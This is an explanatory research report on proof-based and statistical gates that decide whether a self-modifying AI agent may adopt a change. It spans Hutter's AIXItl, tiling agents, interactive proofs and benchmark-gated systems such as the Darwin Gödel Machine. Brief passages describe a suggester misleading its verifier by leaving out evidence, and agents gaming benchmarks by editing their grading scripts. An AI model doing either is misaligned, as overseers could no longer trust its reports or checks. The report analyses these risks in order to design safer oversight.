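An agent without a gate would have trouble using these programs too. Hutter notes that the sequence of faster programs is not computable and that the programs keep getting longer. A search might find $q$ by chance, but the agent would have no general way to tell that $q$ was correct. Blum's theorem guarantees only that such functions exist, and a task that people care about need not be one of them.

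$M$ is another fast program that the gate would reject. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the theory can't prove that $M$ gives the same answers as $p^*$. $M$ relies on every proof it finds, so a proof that $M$ is correct would also establish that the theory is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A verifier using the same theory would therefore never accept $M$ as a suggested replacement for a slow program.

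### AIXItl and proofs about a policy's value

Hutter applied a similar idea to whole agents. AIXI is his mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he describes AIXItl, a version a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per decision.

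Each program outputs an action and a number $w$, which is its claim about the future reward it would earn if it stayed in control. The agent follows the program with the highest claim. Without a check, the most boastful program would win, so AIXItl requires a proof that a program never overrates itself. In every possible history, its claim must satisfy $w \leq V$, where $V$ is the expected future reward from following that program. Hutter calls this property valid approximation. The algorithm works as follows:

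1. Before the first decision, generate every string of $l_P$ bits. Keep those that are valid proofs that some program has the property.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. For each decision, run all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

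In the basic suggester-verifier design, the verifier accepts any action at least as good as the fallback and leaves the rest of the choice to the suggester, which may pick a mediocre action. AIXItl solves this problem by choosing the action with the highest proven lower bound, so a program can't win with a mediocre action when another program has proved a higher value.

The setup takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each decision then takes about $2^l \cdot t$. The proof has to describe the program, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. Hutter concedes that the setup therefore takes much longer than any reasonable number of decisions.

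Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But this ranking compares the rewards that programs claim, so one program ranks at least as high as another if it always claims at least as much. A program that chooses excellent actions but can't justify a high claim ranks low. Any program can pass the proof check by always claiming zero, since zero never overstates its value, but then the agent will almost never use the actions it proposes. AIXItl can therefore miss a good action even after the program proposing it has passed the check, and the fallback rate would not show this.

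Hutter acknowledges that a program may find good actions quickly but take far too long to prove a high reward for them. He doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without some process of justification, but accepts that this process might not translate into an estimate of expected reward. He also notes that a program might never overestimate its reward but have no proof of this, or only one longer than $l_P$. A ​further problem, unrelated to proof, is that the agent can change programs at every step, and a new program may be unable to continue the old one's strategy, as when one chess player takes over another's game.

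However, the proof requirement in this model causes losses only because time, program length and proof length are limited. A program can compute better and better lower bounds that approach the best achievable value, although it cannot determine how close they are. Consider a program that does this for $i$ steps and then outputs its best bound so far and the corresponding action. The theory can prove that this program never overrates itself, and its claim approaches the best achievable value as $i$ grows. The limits still matter a great deal, because this convergence is extremely slow.

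### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

A theorem with a hopelessly long proof in one theory may have a short one in another. Gödel stated a result of this kind in 1936 for a series of theories. The series starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, followed by second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, and so on. Each theory proves statements that the one before it can't. Some statements provable in both also have much shorter proofs in the later theory, and no computable function limits how much shorter they can be.

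Gödel never published a proof of his speed-up theorem. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps. It shows that there is a series of statements that can all be proved within some fixed number of steps in the stronger theory, while the number of steps they need in the weaker theory grows without limit.

For example, the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic had such a proof, it could also prove that the proof existed, and it would contradict itself. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every shorter string, but that proof is longer than a googolplex of symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the short argument above becomes a proof.

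The effect also occurs in statements that don't refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found an example about trees (branching diagrams). His statement is that, for some number $n$, every sequence of $n$ trees whose $k$th tree has at most $k+10$ points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least $2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2}}}}}$ symbols, where the tower contains a thousand 2s.

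So designers can sometimes help an agent find a proof for a good action by adding an axiom, without a faster search or a larger verifier. They then have to trust the axiom, because the agent's guarantee holds only if the enlarged theory is sound. Set theory is much stronger than the theories in these examples, but even there, some statements have short proofs only with axioms that go beyond it.

Proof length also matters for an agent that wants to trust its own theory $T$. The agent can't prove in $T$ that $T$ is consistent, but it can prove that $T$ contains no proof of a contradiction with $n$ or fewer symbols. That might be enough for a successor that will only read proofs up to that length. Buss reports results by Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showing that the length of the agent's proof must be roughly proportional to $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. To rule out contradictions a trillion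 symbols long, the agent would need a proof of comparable size.

### Claims too long to write down

The verifier also has to read the proof, so even if the suggester found an astronomically long one, the verifier couldn't check it by reading it through. An interactive proof avoids this by replacing the written proof with a series of questions and answers. The verifier chooses its questions at random, and a prover making a false claim will almost certainly answer at least one incorrectly.

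Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are really different, meaning that relabelling the points of one can't turn it into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the two networks at random, scramble its labels and ask the prover which one it started with. If the networks are really different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in 20 rounds in a row is about one in a million.

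*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) gives a general definition of an interactive proof. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can use such proofs to check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. For example, a written proof that a move in a game wins whatever the opponent does may have to include a reply to every possible line of play. An interactive proof lets the verifier confirm the claim without reading every reply.

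Two provers that can't communicate with each other can convince the verifier of even more claims, because it can compare their answers. These claims include "this theorem has a proof in $T$ of at most $2^n$ symbols", which is directly useful to a suggester-verifier agent. But the designers would have to stop two powerful, untrusted programs from coordinating.

Practical versions of the method already exist. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker, a tool that determines whether a system satisfies a specification, with interactive certification of its results. In machine learning, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which researchers train to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier must resist false proofs from every possible prover, but researchers measure how often the model convinces it only over a particular distribution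 of questions. Similarly, a suggester-verifier agent's guarantee covers all suggesters, but its usefulness depends on the decisions it faces.

Interactive proofs make long proofs easier to check, but the prover still has to work out the answer. The standard definition gives the prover unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies a more realistic kind to AI safety, doubly efficient interactive proofs, which also limit the prover's running time. It also discusses interactive arguments, where a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can compute. Relying on such arguments would therefore be risky for a gate whose suggester was chosen for its power.

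Hutter speculated that holographic proofs, which are written in a special format that a checker can test very quickly, might reduce his constants to their logarithms. This seems too optimistic, because the exponential part of $c_p$ in his own derivation comes from the number of candidate proofs. Faster checking would reduce only the factor of $l^2$.

### A million candidates

None of these results shows how much value an agent loses when the suggester can find proofs for only some of its ideas. An example invented for this report shows what the loss depends on. Suppose a suggester proposes a million candidate actions whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution. The fallback has the average value, and we measure value in standard deviations above it.

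On average, the best of a million draws is about 4.86. If the suggester can find proofs for a random 1% of the candidates, the agent chooses from 10,000, and the best of those averages about 3.85. Losing 99% of its options therefore reduces the agent's possible gain by only about a fifth. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula that gives almost the same figures, 4.87 and 3.86.

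Now suppose the suggester can find proofs for every candidate except the top 1%. The best remaining candidate is just below the cutoff, at about 2.33. The agent loses more than half of the possible gain by losing only 1% of its options.

The link between value and ease of proof is probably partial. We can model this by giving each candidate a second normally distributed score for how easy it is to prove, and letting the suggester find proofs for the easiest 1%. The last two rows of the table show the results for correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 between this score and value.

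| Candidates with findable proofs | Share of candidates | Best value | Gain lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 4.86 | 0% |
| A random 99% | 99% | 4.86 | Less than 0.1% |
| A random 1% | 1% | 3.85 | 21% |
| All except the top 1% | 99% | 2.33 | 52% |
| Easiest 1%, better actions easier to prove | 1% | 4.75 | 2% |
| Easiest 1%, better actions harder to prove | 1% | 2.05 | 58% |

The link between value and provability matters much more than the share of candidates that the agent loses. With only 1% of the candidates left, the agent loses almost none of the gain if good actions tend to be easier to prove, but more than half of it if they tend to be harder. A favourable link doesn't have to be perfect to help. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the best candidate on one trait is rarely the best on another, even when the two are closely related, but is usually well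 above average on both.

The link also determines whether a stronger search would help. If proofs are available for a random 1% of candidates, the suggester can generate 100 million candidates instead of one million. About a million of them will have proofs, and the best of those is again about 4.86. If proofs stop at a fixed level of value, the agent stays at 2.33 however many candidates the suggester generates, because the gate rejects any better action the search finds.

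Losing a random share of the candidates is fairly harmless if their values follow a normal distribution, because the best values are close together. The loss can be severe if a few actions are worth far more than the rest. Suppose actions ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare. The best of 10,000 candidates is then typically worth only about a tenth as much as the best of a million, so an agent with proofs for a random 1% of the million would lose around 90% of the value.

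## Proofs about an uncertain physical world

An agent can prove that an action is worthwhile without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose a model gives an action a 70% chance of being worth 0.80 and a 30% chance of being worth 0.20. Its expected utility is 0.62, and a few lines of arithmetic prove that this beats a fallback worth 0.50. But the proof takes the model's probabilities as given. If the true chance of the better outcome is 40%, the action's expected utility is 0.44, so the fallback is better even though the proof is valid.

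A proof-restricted agent in the physical world needs a model that is both accurate and definite enough to prove things from. A good action can fail the proof requirement because the model is too vague about it.

### Expected utility without the calculation

Fallenstein and Soares leave the definition of $EU$ open, but they allow it to include a probability distribution over different environments. A simple version would be

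$$EU(o,a) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid o)\,U(e,a)$$

where $e$ runs over the environments the agent considers possible, $P(e \mid o)$ is the probability of each one given the observation, and $U(e,a)$ is how well action $a$ does there.

With 1,000 independent yes-or-no unknowns, there are $2^{1000}$ environments, or about $10^{301}$. No computer could add up that many terms, but the agent may not have to. If it can prove that $a$ does at least as well as the fallback in every environment, the target theorem follows, whatever the probabilities are.

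If $a$ does worse in some environments, the proof has to use the environments' probabilities. For example, the agent might prove that the bad environments have a total probability of at most 1% and that $a$ gains at least 0.02 in all the others. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bad environments contribute an expected loss of at most 0.01, and the others contribute an expected gain of at least 0.0198.

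### When the boundary breaks down

Most formal models treat an agent as something outside its environment that receives observations and sends out actions. A real computer is part of its environment, and a hot lamp next to it could corrupt its memory. Fallenstein and Soares allow for this when an agent considers an action $a$ that would leave it running a new policy, $\pi'$:

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

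Here $P'(o')$ is the probability that the agent's next observation is $o'$. $P'(*)$ is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the agent doesn't simply observe something and follow its policy. $EU'_*$ is the expected utility if that happens.

The target theorem then follows from two conditions. First, the new policy must do at least as well as its own fallback after every possible observation. Second, if we replace $\pi'$ in the formula with that new fallback, the total must be at least the expected utility of the old fallback.

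Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.50, the new one is worth 0.52 as long as the boundary holds, and a breakdown is worth nothing. With a 2% risk of breakdown, the new fallback's expected utility is about 0.51, and the agent can go ahead. With a 5% risk, it is 0.494, and the second condition fails. The agent needs a proven upper limit on the probability of a breakdown, but it doesn't need to model the breakdown in detail, because it can treat every breakdown as worth zero, the lowest possible utility.

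The second condition doesn't count any gains the new suggester might achieve. Suppose the successor keeps the old fallback, still worth 0.50 while everything works, and the switch adds a 0.1% risk of a worthless outcome. The total falls to 0.4995, so the condition fails, even if the new suggester would probably raise the agent's utility to 0.80. To justify the switch, the agent would have to prove something about how much the new suggester will gain, which is difficult if the new suggester is cleverer than the old one.

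### Soares's causal graphs

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) translates this argument into causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In these graphs, an agent is a node that turns its inputs into outputs according to some function. It can build a successor if one of its outputs is another node whose function it can set.

The agent has to prove four things in its theory $T$:

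1. The successor either takes its own fallback action or has a proof, in its theory $T'$, that another action is at least as good.
2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own.
3. Statements of the relevant kind that $T'$ proves are true.
4. Taking action $a$ installs the intended program with probability 1.

The third requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle. The fourth is a claim about the world, and Soares concedes that it is very strong. Cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents could interfere with the installation. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk would make the claim false, however much the agent stood to gain.

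He therefore replaces the second and fourth requirements with a single weaker one. Let $p$ be the probability that the installation fails. The agent has to prove that

$$p\,E[U \mid \text{failure}] + (1-p)\,E[U \mid \text{new fallback}] \geq E[U \mid \text{old fallback}]$$

The middle term is the expected utility if the installation works and the successor then follows its fallback. This is the second of Fallenstein and Soares's conditions, with $p$ in place of $P'(*)$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

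The weaker requirement lets the agent take reasonable risks, but the agent still has to prove that the risk is small enough, and the failure probability in that proof comes from the model.

### Why Botworld is easier than the physical world

Soares shows that Botworld, the simulated world that Kumar and Fallenstein later used, can meet these requirements. MIRI released it as a Haskell program, so its complete laws of nature are available as code. It is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on that cell and its neighbours.

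Soares turns a Botworld game into a causal graph by creating a node for every square at every time step, along with nodes for the robots, their inputs and each tick of their processors. He draws the arrows according to the game's rules. A robot that knows the rules well enough can then prove that it will install a program with certainty, either in itself for the next time step or in another robot that it builds in its square when it has the parts.

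Botworld still contains some uncertainty, because robots can destroy one another and a robot can't see another's program without inspecting it. A robot that might be attacked would need the weaker requirement and a probability for the attack.

The physical world lacks the exact rules that Botworld has. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), traditional models of rational agents assume that the agent knows how its environment responds to its actions and can model it in every detail. An agent that is part of the physical world has to use a model small enough to fit inside that world. A Botworld robot can't store its whole world either, but it can still prove general facts from short, exact rules. Botworld also leaves out some physical effects, such as the waste heat that every real computer releases into its surroundings.

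A simplified model can still give a valid guarantee if its errors are on the safe side, as in Steinhardt's method of including some moves that the real system can't make. But the guarantee depends on the model including everything that matters, which can't be proved from the model's own axioms. Engineers can collect evidence that the model is complete enough, and some controllers check their model against sensor readings while they run. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that rely on proofs about a formal model of the world, and one of the main disputes over it is whether anyone could write a good enough model for a powerful AI.

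### Evidence that the suggester leaves out

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) began with agents that act only when they can prove that an action achieves a goal. They then tried to give these agents sensors and probabilities.

Sensors cause difficulties because a successor will see things that its builder hasn't seen. The builder could check what the successor would do for every combination of readings, but 30 on-off sensors have more than a billion combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead had the builder prove, using set theory, that the successor accepts a reading only when it matches the true state of the environment. With this approach, each builder in a chain of successors needs a stronger theory than the agent it builds, although Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought another of their techniques could probably avoid this.

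Once proofs involve probabilities, an untrusted suggester can mislead the verifier with a valid proof. Suppose the agent accepts any action with a proven expected value of at least $20. A bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, so its expected value is $30 and it passes. If the suggester has already seen the coin land on tails, the bet is worth only $10, but the suggester could leave out what it saw and submit the proof that the expected value is $30.

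With probabilities, a suggester can do harm by leaving something out. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where new facts never invalidate a proof. There, a suggester that withholds something can at worst leave the agent without a proof, and the agent then falls back.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's solution requires an agent to observe every uncertain variable before it acts. Its builder can then trust it, but few agents in the physical world could meet this condition. Their system also cannot revise a probability. If an agent gave a variable the value 0.7 and later observed that it was 1, the system would contain the contradiction $0.7=1$.

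Fallenstein and Soares's framework avoids the problem differently. Its $EU(o,a)$ depends on the agent's whole observation, so the suggester can't leave part of it out. But the proof must then account for everything the agent observed, including many readings that may not matter.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered what the agent should have to prove. A fixed threshold for expected utility permits strange choices. Suppose the threshold is 2 quadrillion units of utility and the agent finds an action that is sure to achieve 10 quadrillion. It could take that action with 30% probability, do nothing with 60% probability, and destroy 10 quadrillion units with 10% probability. The expected utility of this lottery is exactly 2 quadrillion, which meets the threshold.

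They thought comparing each action with a default, as the suggester-verifier design does, was more promising, but this can also waste a great deal. They imagined an agent that is supposed to protect humanity from an asteroid and does nothing by default. The first improvement it finds is to save 1,000 people and then shut down, so it accepts and loses the chance to save billions.

### Agents that use probabilities without proofs

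Some later work on agents that trust their successors drops the requirement for proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. They assume that the environment rewards or penalises the agent only for its outward behaviour, not for how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't realistically work out all its decisions in a single computation. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, their simplest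 proof needs a further assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", that its separate decisions fit together well.

They describe these results as sketches. They also assume that every self-modification is certain to work, which is much like the requirement Soares had relaxed eleven years earlier. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* likewise describes the probabilistic setting as "far less explored" than the proof-based one.

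Switching to probabilities doesn't remove every problem of self-reference either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same flaw as the agent that never presses its button. An agent that maximises expected utility also still relies on its model of the world. It misses fewer good actions because it can act on its best guess when it can't prove anything, but it gives up the minimum guarantee that the proof requirement provides.

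### Hibbard's objection

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that for agents in the physical world, "logical certainty is an illusion". He gives two reasons. An agent can't infer the probability of future observations from past ones without assuming prior probabilities, which he considers arbitrary. Even to calculate a correlation in its past data, the agent has to assume its memory is reliable, and physical memory can become corrupted. He concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He makes an exception for pure mathematics, where proofs don't depend on observations.

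Hibbard also objects to the inefficiency of proofs, which he argues prevents logical agents from behaving intelligently. AI made its recent progress after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He prefers to estimate the probability that a system will fail and then make it as small as possible.

Hibbard is right that a proof can't be more reliable than its premises. The boundary-failure term doesn't fully answer his point about memory, because it covers only breakdowns after the decision. If the agent's memory is already corrupt when it decides, the observation $o$ in the target theorem is false.

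But the statistical calculation depends on the same priors and memory, so this dependence is no reason to prefer it to a proof. If an untrusted suggester reports that an action has an expected utility of 0.62, the figure might be a mistake or a lie. A valid proof rules out both, as long as the designers chose the model and the suggester can't alter it. The agent can also reduce its dependence on a single prior by proving that an action beats the fallback under every prior in some range, though fewer actions will pass this stricter test.

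Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most about $10^{124}$ bits of information, and argues that agents therefore don't need theories about infinite sets. Every statement about a finite model is decidable, so he believes that agents could avoid the Löbian obstacle and the other difficulties that come from Gödel's theorems. In principle, an agent could then prove every true target theorem by checking all the cases. Hibbard accepts that an agent with limited memory and speed may still fail to find the proofs. Such an agent would still lose good actions, but because of those limits rather than incompleteness.

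### An action worth 0.60

Suppose the agent can prove that its fallback is worth 0.50. Another action is worth 0.90 if it succeeds and 0.30 if it fails. It actually succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.60. But the agent's axioms imply only that the chance of success is between 25% and 75%, so the agent can prove only that the action is worth between 0.45 and 0.75. Because 0.45 is less than 0.50, the agent can't prove the target theorem, and the verifier rejects the action.

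The action beats the fallback whenever its chance of success is more than one in three, so the designers only need to raise the lower limit above that. If they test the action 100 times and it succeeds 50 times, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If they add these limits as an axiom, the agent can prove that the action is worth at least 0.54, so the action passes. Lowering only the upper limit would make the model more precise without changing the outcome.

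The new axiom might be false, because the method behind it produces an interval that misses the true value about one time in 20, and because the test conditions may differ from those in which the agent will act. The proof adds no error, but it can't remove either risk.

The designers could also get the action approved without tests by adding a prior. If they treat every chance of success between 25% and 75% as equally likely, the expected utility is exactly 0.60 and the action passes. If they treat only chances between 25% and 40% as possible, and all of those as equally likely, the expected utility is 0.495 and the verifier rejects the action. Both priors are consistent with the original axioms, so the decision here depends entirely on which prior the designers choose, which is the kind of choice Hibbard calls arbitrary.

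The value of the fallback may be uncertain too, since even doing nothing has consequences that depend on the rest of the world. Suppose the agent can prove only that the fallback is worth between 0.35 and 0.65, for reasons unrelated to the other action. That action must then be worth at least 0.65 to be sure of beating the fallback. Its true value is 0.60, so no improvement in the model of that action alone can get it accepted.

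The outcome is different if the two values are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose both depend on tomorrow's weather, but the action is always worth exactly 0.10 more than the fallback. If the action is worth between 0.45 and 0.75, as in the original example, the fallback is worth between 0.35 and 0.65. The ranges overlap, but the agent can prove that the action is better in any weather.

| Provable value of the action | Provable value of the fallback | Verdict |
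|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.75 | Exactly 0.50 | Rejected |
| 0.54 to 0.66 | Exactly 0.50 | Accepted |
| Exactly 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65, for unrelated reasons | Rejected |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.65, always 0.10 below the action | Accepted |

The agent therefore needs an accurate model only of the differences between the action and the fallback, not of everything that affects its utility. This favours actions that change only a few things, such as running the same factory with one valve set differently. A strong suggester's best plans may often change many things at once, and proving that those plans beat the fallback requires a much more complete model.

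## Experiments that accept statistical evidence instead of proof

An agent that can't prove a change is an improvement can still test it. Several research groups have built gates that accept unproven changes based on either plain benchmark scores or a statistical certificate, which has a stated chance of being wrong. The agent gives up certainty, and the evidence covers only the kinds of task in the test. These experiments also measure how much improvement is lost when a careful gate rejects good changes, a question the theorems about proof leave open.

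### High-confidence policy improvement

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement, a reinforcement learning method that keeps the old policy unless a confidence bound favours a new one.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes one method, which uses a standard learning algorithm to derive a new policy from recorded data. The method mixes the new policy with the old one in eleven proportions, from all new to all old, and calculates a lower bound on each mixture's performance. It returns the mixture with the highest bound.

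The bound has to come from recorded behaviour, because nobody has run the new policy yet. The method therefore gives an episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that episode counts $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times. The estimate can then depend on a handful of episodes, which pushes the lower bound far below the estimate. So the method needs much more data before it changes the policy when the new policy is very different from the old one or the episodes are long.

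*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* tested the method as a competitor at confidence levels of only 10% and even zero, which offer very little protection. Presumably a 95% requirement would have left the old policy in place too often for a useful comparison. Thomas and his co-authors offered a less conservative bound based on Student's t-test, which needs an extra assumption about how the estimates are distributed. Designers can thus get more changes accepted by assuming more, much as they can by adding axioms to a proof system.

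### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped both the proof and the confidence bound. They considered it impossible in practice to prove a benefit for most changes to an AI system. For example, a test-running tool designed for one setup may confuse a coding agent that works in another, even though such a tool would seem useful.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a small program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes like this:

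1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. The system did worse in comparison runs where the program making the changes stayed fixed, and in those where each agent always built on the latest version.

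The fourth step filters very little. It admits even an agent that scores worse than its parent, because that agent may have better descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. A rule that every accepted change must be an improvement would block paths that pass through worse agents, unless the suggester explored them privately and proposed only the final version. The comparison runs don't show how much such a rule would hold back the search, because the agent in those runs always builds on the latest version, even when it is a bad one.

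Benchmark scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The system first tries each agent on ten tasks, then tests the promising ones on more. An agent that can solve 20% of tasks has about a 3% chance of solving at least five out of ten, so among 80 such agents, two or three would do so by luck. This is why the later tests matter. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* reports that a single evaluation of the same system can swing by several points on borderline tasks. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models had probably seen SWE-bench during training.

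Repeated selection adds to these problems. A harness is the collection of prompts, tools and code around a language model. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), picking whatever scores highest amplifies any shortcut the test allows, and an agent with write access to its grading scripts can raise its score by editing them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that changes accepted on test scores can overfit the test or make the agent lose old skills. The score can then diverge from true performance, as it did in Moser and colleagues' example with slow correct answers.

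Later designs use stricter rules. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests each edit on held-out tasks and accepts it only if performance improves without unacceptable losses elsewhere. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) requires an improvement to exceed a set margin and also limits the modified system's capacity (roughly, how many different patterns it could fit). The paper proves that general guarantees about learning from data still hold after self-modification only if such a limit exists. Without one, an agent could grow until it memorised its test. But a capacity limit excludes some good changes, whatever their test results.

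### An error budget for an endless series of changes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical guarantee. A 2026 revision added new experiments and narrowed several earlier claims.

In their setting, the utility of a system $s$ is its expected score $U(s)$ on a fixed distribution of tasks. At attempt $k$, the gate compares a candidate $c_k$ with the current system $s_k$. Accepting the candidate is an error if $U(c_k) \leq U(s_k)$, so accepting a change that leaves utility the same is also an error.

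The designers choose a total error budget, $\delta$, and split it among the attempts. The test at attempt $k$ may accept a candidate that is no improvement with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The chance of making even one such error, over any number of attempts, is then

$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \leq \sum_k \alpha_k \leq \delta.$$

One way to split a budget of 0.05 is $\alpha_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)]$, which allows 0.025 for the first attempt, about 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. An attempt uses up its share even if the gate rejects the candidate.

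The suggester may use everything that happened earlier, including previous test results, to choose a candidate, but it must choose before the gate draws fresh test data. Like a proof gate's guarantee, this gate's guarantee holds however the suggester finds its candidates.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each task, bets a fixed fraction of its money that the candidate will outscore the current system. It can accept the candidate only once its total reaches $1/\alpha_k$ units, which is 2,200 at the tenth attempt. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching that total is at most $\alpha_k$. The gate can check its total at any time and stop early without weakening this guarantee.

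With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change is an improvement and utility never falls. But this guarantee covers only average scores on the chosen tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that it does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases, and that their test does not check whether switching now is better than continuing to search, as the original Gödel machine does. The agent also can't change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, and the designers need a separate argument to change any of these. This restriction avoids the difficulty of trusting a successor with a new verifier only because the agent is not allowed to build one.

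### The price of fewer mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested how much the gate hurts performance on a small problem where they knew the true value of every option. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves, and its utility is the percentage of estimates within a given tolerance. It can divide each curve into 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 or 64 intervals, and it starts with 16. The suggester proposes moving one or two places up or down this list.

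They compared four policies over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. "Screening only" accepts a candidate that does better on eight sampled tasks. "Separate 5% tests" adds a proper test after the screening but has no overall budget. The statistical Gödel machine (SGM) does the same with a total budget of 5%. The last policy rejects everything. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Paired observations |
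|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.50% (74.59–78.31) | 75.82% | 320.0 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5% tests | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.68% | 2,634.3 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.66% | 2,848.0 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 47.22% | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 320.0 |
| 0.0001 | Separate 5% tests | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 858.8 |
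| 0.0001 | SGM | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 1,020.7 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 33.33% | 0.0 |

Rejecting every change avoids all harmful ones but loses about 30 percentage points of utility at the looser tolerance. Careless screening recovers about 94% of that loss, but three quarters of its runs accept at least one harmful change. SGM recovers slightly more with no observed errors, but needs nearly nine times as much evidence as screening. At the stricter tolerance, SGM uses three times as much evidence as screening and gains nothing.

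This problem is easy for a cautious gate because there are only seven options, good changes recur, and mistakes are easy to reverse. In a second experiment, each round offered a new random change to an artificial system. A quarter of the changes were large improvements, a fifth were improvements of 0.05, and the rest were useless or harmful. The gate could use at most 512 noisy observations per attempt. The table gives averages per run for two sizes of large improvement.

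| Large improvement | Policy | Improvements accepted | Improvements missed | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | Separate 5% tests | 5.36 | 12.39 | 3.95% | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | SGM | 5.03 | 12.72 | 0.15% | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | Separate 5% tests | 1.30 | 16.44 | 3.95% | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.32 | 17.43 | 0.15% | 0.031 |

A perfect gate would have reached a utility of about 2.9 when the large gains were 0.25 and about 1.4 when they were 0.10. SGM therefore kept about 43% of the available improvement in the first setting but only about 2% in the second. The gate with separate 5% tests kept about 45% and 9%, respectively.

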